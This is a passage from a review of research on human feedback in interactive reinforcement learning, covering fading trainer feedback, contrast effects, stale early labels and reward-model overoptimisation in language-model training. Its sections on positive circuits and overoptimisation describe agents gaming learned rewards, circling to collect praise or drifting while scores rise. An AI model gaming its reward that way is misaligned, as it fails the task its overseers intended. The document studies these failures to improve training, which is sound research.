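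An honest request for help avoids most of these problems. Knox and colleagues suggest that an agent call on its trainer only when it lacks confidence in its decisions. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested a robot that came close to this by asking for attention when it knew no approved action.

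## Does feedback fall because the agent improves or because time passes?

In an ordinary training session the agent gets better as time passes, so a falling feedback rate fits all three explanations. Cobot's logs and the museum study both have this problem. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers might taper their feedback because they judge improvement or because they are tired. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* mentions both influences but doesn't separate them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need situations in which the agent's skill and the time spent training don't rise together.

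### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Satisfied trainers fall silent | Trainers judge improvement | Attention runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent agent suddenly gets worse | Criticism returns and lasts until the agent recovers | Criticism returns, then fades as bad play becomes normal | Little or no reaction |
| A bad agent never improves | Feedback stays frequent | Feedback fades, except for unusually good or bad actions | Feedback falls anyway |
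| The task changes | Feedback returns until the agent has learned the new task | Feedback returns, with strong praise for the first correct actions | Bored trainers may revive, but tired ones won't |
| A fresh trainer meets a competent agent | Little feedback from the start | Some feedback, until the trainer knows what to expect | Frequent feedback that falls at the usual pace |

When a competent agent gets worse, how long the trainer keeps criticising it matters more than whether the criticism resumes. In the earlier example, a good action is worth 1 and a bad action 0, and the trainer reacts only to advantages of at least 0.2 in either direction. Suppose the agent has been choosing the good action 90 per cent of the time and suddenly drops to 10 per cent. While the trainer still expects the old standard, each bad action seems 0.9 worse than usual, so the trainer criticises 90 per cent of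 steps. Once the trainer has adjusted, a bad action seems only 0.1 worse than usual, so they ignore it and praise the 10 per cent of steps with good actions. A trainer with a fixed standard would keep criticising 90 per cent of steps.

A trainer who stays silent after the agent's performance drops may still be watching, because people can miss a change for the worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each of five updates, most participants compared the old agent with the new one. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0 per cent of the time. Those who saw a board chosen to bring out the difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Some of the wrong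 choices were reasonable, since an agent can improve on one board and get worse on the rest. A fair test therefore needs to make the agent visibly worse in the play the trainer is watching.

### Teaching and critiquing

In an experiment that preceded their work on misbehaving agents, Knox and colleagues varied what people believed about their role. Students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed keys to reward or punish its placements. Twenty-seven knew that the agent was learning from them. Another 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning, although their agent was learning from their key presses too. The analysis covers 720 placements per person, in nine intervals of 80. After each interval, the researchers tested the agent's current policy over 20 games.

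The main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent did reasonably well, and that this might hurt the agent's performance. That would have given designers a reason to hide from people that they were training an agent. Some of the researchers instead expected that people who knew they were teaching would be more engaged and give more feedback.

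Neither the feedback rate nor the agents' performance differed significantly between the groups. To find out whether the groups were alike or the experiment was too small to detect a difference, Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors in favour of no difference were 4.67 for feedback and 4.28 for performance. If both hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no difference is now about 82 per cent for feedback and 81 per cent for performance. This is moderate evidence, and both factors would have been lower if the alternative hypothesis had specified smaller differences.

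The Bayes factor of 4.67 also concerns the feedback rate over the whole session, whereas the hypothesis was about a drop partway through. A better test is whether the gap between teachers and critics changed from one interval to the next. It did not change significantly, but Knox and colleagues give no Bayes factor for that result.

The result is evidence against the idea that people cut their feedback sharply because they are teaching and think the agent has learned enough. It doesn't show whether feedback falls because the agent improves or because time passes, since both groups watched an improving agent for the same length of time. A critic may stop commenting on good placements for the same reasons as a teacher, and may get just as bored.

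The instructions may also have hidden a difference between teachers and critics. They told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which sounds like a request to judge every placement. People gave feedback so often that the researchers asked participants in the next experiment to respond only if they felt it was necessary. In that experiment, the group with an ordinary agent gave less feedback than the teachers had, so teachers might have behaved differently from critics if they had been freer to stay silent.

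### Contrast effects in ratings

In MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, the praise for the improving dog may have come from a contrast effect. Such an effect can also make an average performance look poor after an excellent one. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for this effect in ratings of agents that play Atari games. They ran six trials, each with 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who rated a video of a middling agent from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). Some workers had first watched and rated a beginner, which scored about 10 per cent of what the best agents achieve, and others had first watched and rated an expert. A control group rated the middling agent without seeing another first.

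In all three games tested, Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the middling agent lower after an expert and higher after a beginner. The article gives test statistics but no standard effect sizes. The statistics imply that a random person who had seen the expert would give a lower rating than a random control participant 63 to 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. As rank correlations, these effects are between 0.27 and 0.33. Having seen a beginner had a similar or slightly larger effect, of 0.31 to 0.39. (For Beam Rider, the published p-value of less than 0.0001 for the expert condition can't be right. The other figures imply a value between 0.01 and 0.05.)

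The control group saw the middling agent first, while the other two groups saw it after a beginner or an expert. Tiredness can't explain the results, though, because it would have moved both of those groups' ratings in the same direction. But having seen an expert no longer made a significant difference when the Pong score was visible. There was also no clear effect when the target agent had completed 80 per cent of its training, perhaps because people could hardly distinguish it from the expert.

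Ramesh and colleagues suggest that contrast effects explain why feedback drifts and becomes sparse. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because everyone had to give a rating, so it couldn't measure how often people would choose not to give feedback. Also, if an agent improves steadily, contrast with the previous performance should make praise more generous, because each performance follows a slightly worse one. Praise would fade only if people compared the agent with its best performance so far, or if its play was erratic enough for good games to make the next ones look bad.

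To estimate how much a trainer with that longer memory would impair learning, Ramesh and colleagues simulated one. The trainer multiplied each game reward by a factor that started at 1 and shrank as the agent's record score rose. The factor fell either linearly or exponentially, and the trainer updated it either at every new record, every two million steps, or once, halfway through training. The table shows average scores over the last million of the ten million training steps.

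| Game | Full reward | Linear, updated once | Exponential, updated once | Linear, every record | Exponential, every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The loss of up to 98 per cent that the article highlights comes from shrinking rewards exponentially in Breakout. In all four games, agents did better with a single linear reduction than with full rewards, which is hard to reconcile with the article's warning that even a gradual decline leads agents far from the best policy. Ramesh and colleagues also chose the shrinking functions instead of fitting them to the ratings they had collected. The simulation shows that some kinds of fading reward can ruin learning, but it does not measure how much harm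 real trainers do.

### Robots that never improve

No published experiment seems to have kept an agent's competence fixed over a long session while measuring how often trainers volunteer approval or disapproval. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the "steady" dog behaved the same way throughout, but for only three rounds, and trainers had to respond to every step.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent study. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they liked. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a script for all 64 attempts. Without corrections, the weak version of the robot would have succeeded in 25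 per cent of attempts and the strong version in 75 per cent.

People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), the opposite of what we would expect if their attention had run out. This is the best evidence that supervisors can stay attentive to a robot that never improves, at least for a session of this length. But these supervisors had money at stake, and a push rescued the current attempt immediately, whereas pressing an approval key can only improve later behaviour.

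The comparison between the robots offers some support for the idea that people adjust their standards. Supervisors let 11.3 per cent of the weak robot's failures pass, but only 2.8 per cent of the strong robot's. They also unnecessarily corrected 9.8 per cent of the strong robot's sound attempts, compared with 2.0 per cent of the weak robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people would trust the strong robot and stop checking it. They now suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. Supervisors may also have let the weak robot's failures pass to save effort, since these rates imply about 43 corrections per person for the weak robot and 20 for the strong one. The study had only ten people for each combination of skill and style of movement, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

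People's facial reactions to a robot can weaken during a session. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) analysed video of 72 people who played six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. The players pressed keys to give it feedback so that it could learn, but it followed a fixed plan for each game. When the robot crossed to the player's side of the screen to help, players' faces moved less in the last two games than in the middle two. Time alone doesn't explain this drop, because the robot also behaved differently in the last two games, crossing over only after it had cleared its own side. Faces also became slightly less expressive over 24 actions by a robot photographer, which chose its actions partly at random, but expressiveness rose within each run of four actions before a photograph.

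These results suggest that novelty wears off even when a robot isn't improving, but they don't show that people would press an approval key less often. The published Space Invaders data include the key presses, so researchers could check this without running a new study.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers who review code written by AI agents work with the same agents for months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 such reviews by 400 people on the software platform GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. With the reviews ordered by reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

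Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which people inspect less carefully after many good experiences. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. People with well-founded trust, they argue, would have inspected as thoroughly as before. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, even from someone who read every line. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

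They tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the calendar date and found that approval was linked to experience. That comparison is weak because each reviewer's experience grows with the date. Fewer routine checks also may not mean less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often.

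### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would control what people have seen before, how long they have been watching and how well the agent plays now. Three groups could spend 30 minutes giving feedback on recorded play, each watching a weak, middling or strong agent. A fourth group would join afterwards. Everyone would then watch one of two new ten-minute sets of recordings, with half of each group seeing middling play and the other half strong play. Pressing a key would always be optional.

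If only time matters, the three groups that have already watched for 30 minutes should all react less than the newcomers, whatever they watched. If people judge the agent against its earlier play, the same middling play should earn praise from those who watched the weak agent and criticism from those who watched the strong one. If people give less feedback when they are satisfied, strong play should draw less feedback than middling play, even from newcomers. The researchers would have to count praise and criticism separately and record each person's habits, because someone who mainly rewards good actions will react more to a strong agent.

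If the agent never responds to feedback, people may stop pressing keys because it seems pointless, just as Sophie's players stopped giving hints. Telling everyone that they are critiquing recordings would avoid this, since nobody expects a recording to react. Teachers and critics gave feedback at similar rates in Tetris, which is some reason to think that this wouldn't change people's behaviour much. A comparison with a smaller group who believe they are teaching could test this.

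Everyone should stay for the full session and receive the same pay, so that leaving early isn't mistaken for choosing not to give feedback. Near the end, the experimenters could stop the recording and ask what the agent has just done. A person who has been silent but answers correctly was probably still watching. Asking earlier might make people pay more attention and spoil the measurement.

A reminder to give feedback could come last. Candon, Zhou and colleagues studied how the wording and timing of a robot's reminders affect feedback (*Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*). The useful measure here would be how people respond to the agent's next few mistakes. If someone starts criticising the kinds of mistakes they had been letting pass, they had probably stopped paying attention or bothering to respond.

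## What early praise and later silence do to the learner

Whatever the trainer's reason for going quiet, the agent receives a lot of feedback early and little or none later. The effect on learning depends on how the algorithm treats steps without feedback and on whether the early feedback still applies once the agent's behavior changes.

### Twenty rewards, then twenty silences

Suppose that a trainer gives a reward of 1 the first twenty times the agent takes a correct action, and no feedback the next twenty times. A simple learner treats silence as a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves its estimate v a tenth of the way towards each new signal r:

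v ← v + 0.1 × (r − v)

If the estimate is 1 when the trainer stops, each silence multiplies it by 0.9. After twenty silences it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. (An estimate that started at 0 would reach 0.88 after the rewards and fall to 0.11 after the silences.)

The agent may still choose the correct action, since 0.12 is more than 0. But estimates decay only for actions the agent takes. Suppose the trainer also praised a clumsier action twice before the agent found the correct one. The clumsy action's estimate is 0.19, and it stays there while the agent doesn't take that action. After sixteen silences the correct action's estimate has dropped to 0.185, so the agent goes back to the clumsy one. A trainer who is still watching can correct this by punishing the clumsy action. If the trainer has left, the agent alternates between the two actions while both estimates drift towards 0.

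The decay also makes the trainer's mistakes more harmful. One accidental press of the disapproval key, worth −1, lowers an estimate from 1 to 0.8, but it lowers an estimate that has decayed to 0.12 almost to zero, at 0.01.

Given the same forty steps, another learner that weights all the signals equally ends with an estimate of 0.5. TAMER skips silent steps, so its estimate stays at 1. COACH's policy stops changing when the rewards stop, so the action stays as likely as it was at that point. I-SABL counts each silence as evidence for or against the action, depending on what silence seems to have meant elsewhere in the session, but the twenty rewards will usually outweigh the twenty silences.

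A learner that skips silence keeps wrong lessons as well as correct ones. If the trainer now withholds praise because they have seen the agent do something better, TAMER's estimate stays at 1. COACH is also limited because it learns only in episodes in which the trainer gives feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and consider it infeasible for Atari games, where an agent needs thousands of hours of practice.

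Researchers don't always treat silence the same way. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone ignored silent steps in Mountain Car but counted them as feedback of 0 in a grid world. With the grid-world learner's step size of 0.2, twenty silences reduce an estimate of 1 to about 0.01.

### Agents that circle to collect praise

Early praise can cause a different failure if the agent chooses actions by adding up the future rewards it expects. For example, suppose a robot has to cross a grid to a goal, where the task ends. If the trainer has praised many of its steps, some loop of squares may earn more praise than criticism each time round. Reaching the goal would end the praise, so the robot can collect more by circling forever. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

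The discount factor determines whether the learner gets more total reward by circling or by going to the goal. The table compares a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step with a nineteen-step route to the goal that gives 1 per step.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the route to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 19 |

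Later silence can make the agent prefer the loop at lower discount factors too. If the agent counts silence as 0 and the rewards along the route have decayed to 0.12 per step, the route is worth about 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. A loop that the agent hasn't visited since the early praise is still worth 5.

Such loops are common because people tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from two earlier TAMER studies and found that 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

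To test how agents that plan ahead respond to human reward, Knox and Stone trained new agents for 4,000 episodes on predictions of human reward learned from nineteen Mountain Car trainers. With a discount factor of 1, all nineteen agents failed to reach the top of the hill within 400 steps, the worst possible result. Yet each collected more predicted human reward per episode than the corresponding agent with a discount factor of 0, which considers only the next reward. The original trainers had worked with agents that used a discount factor of 0, so they had no chance to adapt their feedback to agents that plan ahead.

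A second experiment gave them that chance. Forty-two people trained a robot live in a grid world with 30 squares, each with one of five discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, even though most trainers at 0.99 and 1 now gave more criticism than praise. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with net praise. (A 2013 paper puts the share at 66.7 per cent, but in the later article that figure is the share of trainers who mostly gave praise.)

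At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any robot that did. A designer who judged progress by human reward would have ranked the robots that failed above those that succeeded. Reward can also understate progress, since Cobot's average reward fell while it was learning what its users liked. Measuring progress requires testing the agent on the task separately or asking the trainer whether it now does what they want.

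Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) proposes fixing this by sending the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal, instead of ending the task, so that reaching the goal leads to more chances for praise. With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did well, and they seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. Of the nineteen successful robots, eighteen could find the goal from all ten squares off the usual route, and nine found a way round when the experimenters blocked that route.

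The remedy worked less well with an algorithm that mostly updates the values of nearby squares, as many algorithms for larger tasks do. Robots using it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for robots that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again responsible. Values start at 0, so squares where the robot has been praised have higher values than squares it has never visited, including those near the goal.

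### Why early labels go out of date

An agent that keeps all its early feedback can still learn poorly later, because that feedback describes behaviour it no longer shows. As its policy improves, the agent reaches different states and takes different actions, a change known as distribution shift. Early labels mostly separate terrible actions from poor ones, so they are little help to a competent agent choosing the best of several good actions.

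When a robot starts learning to walk, it either falls over at once or stays up for a second, and people prefer the clips in which it stays up. A reward model might learn to give upright clips 3 points and fallen ones 0, which predicts a 95 per cent chance that a person prefers the upright clip. Later, the robot no longer falls. One clip shows a smooth stride and another an awkward shuffle, but both get 3 points, so the model predicts a 50 per cent chance for each. If the model happens to give 3.5 points to robots that lean backwards, reinforcement learning will push the robot to lean backwards, because nothing else raises its score.

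Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start of training. Their method normally asks people to label pairs of short clips throughout training, choosing the better clip in each pair. The clips last one or two seconds. With 700 of these labels, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward. The researchers compared the two versions on simulated robots, with 700 labels per run, and on Atari games, with about 5,000.

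The agents with only early labels did poorly. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered in each task, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys. A likely reason is that an untrained agent moves at random, so early clips contain many examples of losing points and hardly any of scoring them.

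A program supplied all the labels in this comparison and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so fatigue, carelessness and shifting standards can't explain the poor results. They were poor because the labels, though correct, were about the wrong behaviour.

The experiment shows the harm of stopping feedback altogether, which is more extreme than what most trainers do. The version that worked was also front-loaded, since it collected a quarter of the robotics labels before training and the rest at a decreasing rate. Unlike the other version, it included some feedback on the agent's later behavior. In the Atari games, the method also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

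Gaps in labelling also seem to matter in the runs with human answers. On most Atari games, people's answers were about as useful as the program's or slightly less so, and often did only as well as 40 per cent fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the contractors' uneven pace, since a burst of answers covers only the situations the agent is in at that moment. On one robotics task, they blame irregular progress on a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

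### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Late queries can have the same weakness as early ones if they show old clips. Many systems store all of the agent's past behaviour and search it for the most informative queries. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the chosen clips often show behaviour the current agent would rarely produce. The answers may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent improve its current behaviour.

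One demonstration of the problem used an agent that had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one and was limited to eight queries. Choosing clips at random from the archive, or by disagreement between models, produced queries about places the agent no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its most recent attempts.

A simple bound explains why. Suppose the agent's pattern of visits has settled, and that the reward model is wrong by ε on average in the situations the agent visits. With a discount factor γ, the resulting error in the agent's value estimates averages at most

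ε / (1 − γ)

plus any error from the value learning itself. At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1. Errors in places the agent never goes don't appear in the formula, so labels that correct them do nothing for the estimates of its current policy.

Hu and colleagues' full method draws queries only from recent attempts, gives recent practice more weight in value learning, and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones. They compared it on six movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks with PEBBLE, a widely used method that searches the whole archive of attempts for queries. A program answered the queries, as in Christiano and colleagues' comparison.

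| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues' method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

The new method had the higher average on all nine tasks, but each average covers only five runs, and results varied widely. On the four-legged walking task, the standard deviation was about 300 points for both methods, much more than the gap between their averages. These scores also reflect all three changes together. A separate test on three movement tasks gives better evidence for the effect of query choice. Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE selected its clips, and performance improved considerably. When they went back to drawing a fifth or a half of the queries from the whole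 archive, their method did worse.

On some tasks, the agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the feedback ended. Labels about its current behaviour guided the next stage of learning well, but not later stages. When feedback continued throughout training, the four-legged robot ended up running better than the one trained on the true reward.

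Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that asking only about current behaviour also carries a risk. If an agent has settled on a mediocre way of doing the task, all its recent clips will show that way, so people's answers can't reveal that they would prefer something else. The clips also become so alike that people struggle to tell them apart. To address this, they train several agents on one shared reward model. One maximises the predicted reward, and the others earn a bonus for behaving recognisably differently, provided their predicted reward stays close enough to the first agent's. In simulations, this method escaped poor solutions that a single agent got stuck on, and it coped better with evaluators who made mistakes on similar clips.

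Despite their apparent disagreement, both papers recommend asking about behaviour that is relevant to the agent now. Driss and colleagues also recommend asking about nearby alternatives that the agent hasn't tried. Neither paper gives a reason to keep asking about the agent's clumsy attempts from the first minutes.

### Language models trained on labels collected in advance

Developers of language models often front-load feedback by design. In the standard procedure, they train a model to imitate good responses, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its responses, and then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. As this last stage continues, the language model's responses become less like the ones people judged. The reward model's scores keep rising, but the quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. To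 limit this, developers commonly penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, although the penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

More labels on the starting model's responses may not help. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain that a reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting it involves a compromise. Unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would give the best compromise for those responses, but a different one would generally be better for the responses the model writes later.

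Their remedy gives old labels new weights. Let p₁ and p₂ be the starting model's probabilities of writing the two responses in a pair, and q₁ and q₂ the current model's. The pair's weight is

(q₁ × q₂) / (p₁ × p₂)

The pair counts nine times as much if both responses have become three times as likely, and a ninth as much if both have become a third as likely. The reward model's training then relies mainly on the old comparisons that most resemble what the language model writes now.

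Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a small language model that summarises online posts, using a larger reward model in place of people. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time. Two rounds of reweighting, with no new labels, raised this to 73.6 per cent.

The reweighting probably explains only part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty at each round so that it measured distance from the latest version of the language model instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6 per cent, the new penalty with the old reward model 67.5 per cent, and the full method 71.7 per cent, so about two thirds of the gain came without reweighting any label. They also made the weights nearly equal, because very uneven weights make the result unreliable. They did this by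 raising the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Their results are better evidence that standard training doesn't get full value from old labels than that reweighting fixes distribution shift.

The obvious alternative is to collect new labels during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several ways of doing this on Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters:

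- The fixed version collected all its labels on the starting model's responses.
- The periodic version retrained the model after every 25,600 labels and collected the next ones on the new model's responses.
- The continuous version updated both models after every 64 labels.
- The last version also updated continuously, but asked about the pairs of responses on which its reward estimates were most uncertain.

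All three versions with refreshed labels did much better than the fixed one. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the last version performed as well as the fixed version did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that this tenfold reduction would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but that projection extends their curves well beyond the data.

The tenfold figure combines the effect of fresh labels with that of better questions. Even the continuous version differed from the fixed one in more than timing, because it trained on the best and worst of sixteen responses while the fixed version trained on random pairs. The periodic version gives the fairest comparison because it differed from the fixed one only in renewing the responses. The rater was also simulated, using the much larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these results don't show how human raters would cope with thousands of questions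 about increasingly similar responses.

Frequent updates with fresh labels don't guarantee stable training. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They reinforce a response using a signal equal to its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half, so a response that would probably lose becomes less likely. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

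Some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting more human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that uses the reward model to score the language model's latest responses, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model further on the rest, labelled good or bad according to those scores. This method can't correct a preference that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence.

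### When early labels are enough

In some studies, labels collected in advance worked well. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a maze task in which six people compared clips from a fixed set of recordings. Each person answered 100 queries, and the researchers trained agents on samples of just 15 answers. The resulting policies were about as good as those trained on the true reward.

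*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) reports a more mixed result for language models used in counselling. It compares training on an existing set of preferences with training on preferences between responses the model itself wrote. Both used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. Training on the model's own responses gave consistently better results for a model with three billion parameters, but for one with eight billion it only about matched the best results reached during training on the existing set. Both models improved and then got worse when trained on the existing set, so a developer would have had to stop training at the right time.

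The study calls the second kind of data "online", but the model wrote its responses in a single round before training changed it, so these labels were also early. They gave steadier results because they matched the model's own starting behaviour, which suggests that early labels can support one round of improvement if they cover responses like the model's own. The study doesn't show how well they would work over many rounds.

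Which method works better also depends on the number of labels. When Ackermann and colleagues used fewer labels, methods that learn directly from the labelled pairs did better than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but with more labels they did worse. A reward model fitted to few labels scores new responses unreliably, so it can be safer to stay close to the responses people have judged.

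Early labels can be enough if they cover the behaviours the agent will later need to choose between. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this shifts the work of exploration to whoever collects the data. A researcher with a large archive of recordings may have this coverage before training starts, but a trainer with an approval key usually doesn't, because at the start of the session the trainer can only judge what a beginner does.

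## Is early feedback worth more than late feedback?

Early feedback can improve more of an agent's training run, but the trainer is judging a beginner's behaviour. Suppose one judgement raises an agent's score by one point per game for the rest of a 1,000-game run. If the trainer gives it after 100 games, it adds 900 points to the run's total. If the trainer gives it after 900 games, it adds only 100, though the agent finishes the run playing equally well in both cases. Early feedback therefore has an almost automatic advantage in experiments that measure total reward or speed of learning, but not in those that compare final policies.

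Agents that learn faster at first can perform worse later. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated running robots on comparisons between clips, judged by a program, and varied the clip length from robot to robot. Robots trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps, and robots trained on 50-step clips overtook them.

### Early, sporadic and late advice

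Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) varied the timing of human advice in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Ten volunteers advised an agent that was learning a small version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food and one ghost on a 5-by-5 grid. When a volunteer indicated the best action, the agent received a positive signal for that action and a negative one for the others. It also learned from the game's points. A run lasted 30,000 games and took 60 to 90 minutes. The screen showed volunteers the share of steps on which they had given advice, and the default target was 1 per cent.

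The volunteers gave advice mainly early in the run, mainly late, or at a regular rate throughout. Early advice was far more efficient than either alternative, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people should intervene as early as possible. They show the result as learning curves but don't report a significance test or the size of the difference.

Their design gave late advice little chance. The agent multiplied the human signal by a weight that started at 1 and fell by the same amount after every game:

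weight after n games = 1 − n / 30,000

The average weight on advice was 0.95 in the first tenth of the run and 0.05 in the last tenth. The same advice therefore counted nineteen times as much at the start as at the end, so late advice would have looked weak even if it had been just as good.

Late advice was also less necessary because the agent was learning from the game's points. An agent that learns from points alone needs roughly 30,000 games to master this version of Pac-Man, so by the later games it had already learned much of what a volunteer could teach it. A TAMER agent learns only from its trainer and would still depend on that trainer at that stage.

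Yu and colleagues also had a program give early advice, which at the 1 per cent target was limited to the first 300 games. Agents that learned from people did better than those that learned from the program. The program compared each move with a single winning policy and marked any departure as wrong, even if the move was part of another winning strategy, while people approved of several good strategies. Experiments with simulated trainers may therefore understate what early human advice can do.

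### Reliable advice and frequent advice

The value of late feedback also depends on whether it is still correct. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested how much the correctness of feedback matters compared with its frequency in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. A second agent that had already learned the task, rather than a human trainer, sometimes told the robot what to do next. The robot earned 1 point for finishing, lost 1 for a mistake it could not recover from, such as reaching for an object with its hand full, and lost 0.01 for every other step.

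The experimenters varied how often the robot received advice, from a quarter of its steps to all of them, and how often the advice was correct (its "consistency"). They trained 100 robots for each experiment. The robots' performance depended heavily on how often the advice was correct and only slightly on how often it was given. With advice on a quarter of the steps, robots whose advice was correct 75 or 80 per cent of the time did about as well as robots that learned alone. At 95 per cent, they did about as well as robots with perfect advice. When the advice was 75 per cent correct, giving more of it slightly lowered the robots' rewards.

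A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the robot always follows the advice it gets. The table shows its chance of completing an attempt without receiving any wrong advice.

| Advice that is correct | Advice on 5 steps | Advice on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the table-cleaning task, one wrong action could end the attempt, so frequent but unreliable advice kept robots from reaching the later steps. Bad advice would do less harm in a task where the robot could recover from mistakes.

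Yu and colleagues found something similar with simulated trainers in Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Advice that came on 1 per cent of the steps and was correct 80 per cent of the time sped up learning with every method they tried. When the agent got advice on every step but only half of it was correct, all four standard methods did badly, and one never settled on a policy. Raising the share of correct advice from 50 to 51 per cent made one of the methods slightly better than learning without advice.

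Errors in comparisons and ratings can do as much damage, depending on the algorithm and the kind of error. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) reversed 10 per cent of a program's answers on two robot-arm tasks, and success rates dropped sharply. On a balancing task, Kharyal and colleagues found that their own rating method, R4, did about as well with 80 per cent of the ratings wrong as an older method, RbRL, did with 10 per cent wrong. But each of these errors moved a clip only to an adjacent class, so a bad clip was never rated excellent.

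None of these experiments varied the trainer's reliability during a run, though a real trainer's reliability probably does change. A trainer who tires may make more mistakes late in the session, which would favour early feedback, but a newcomer who is still learning the controls or deciding what good play looks like may make more at the start.

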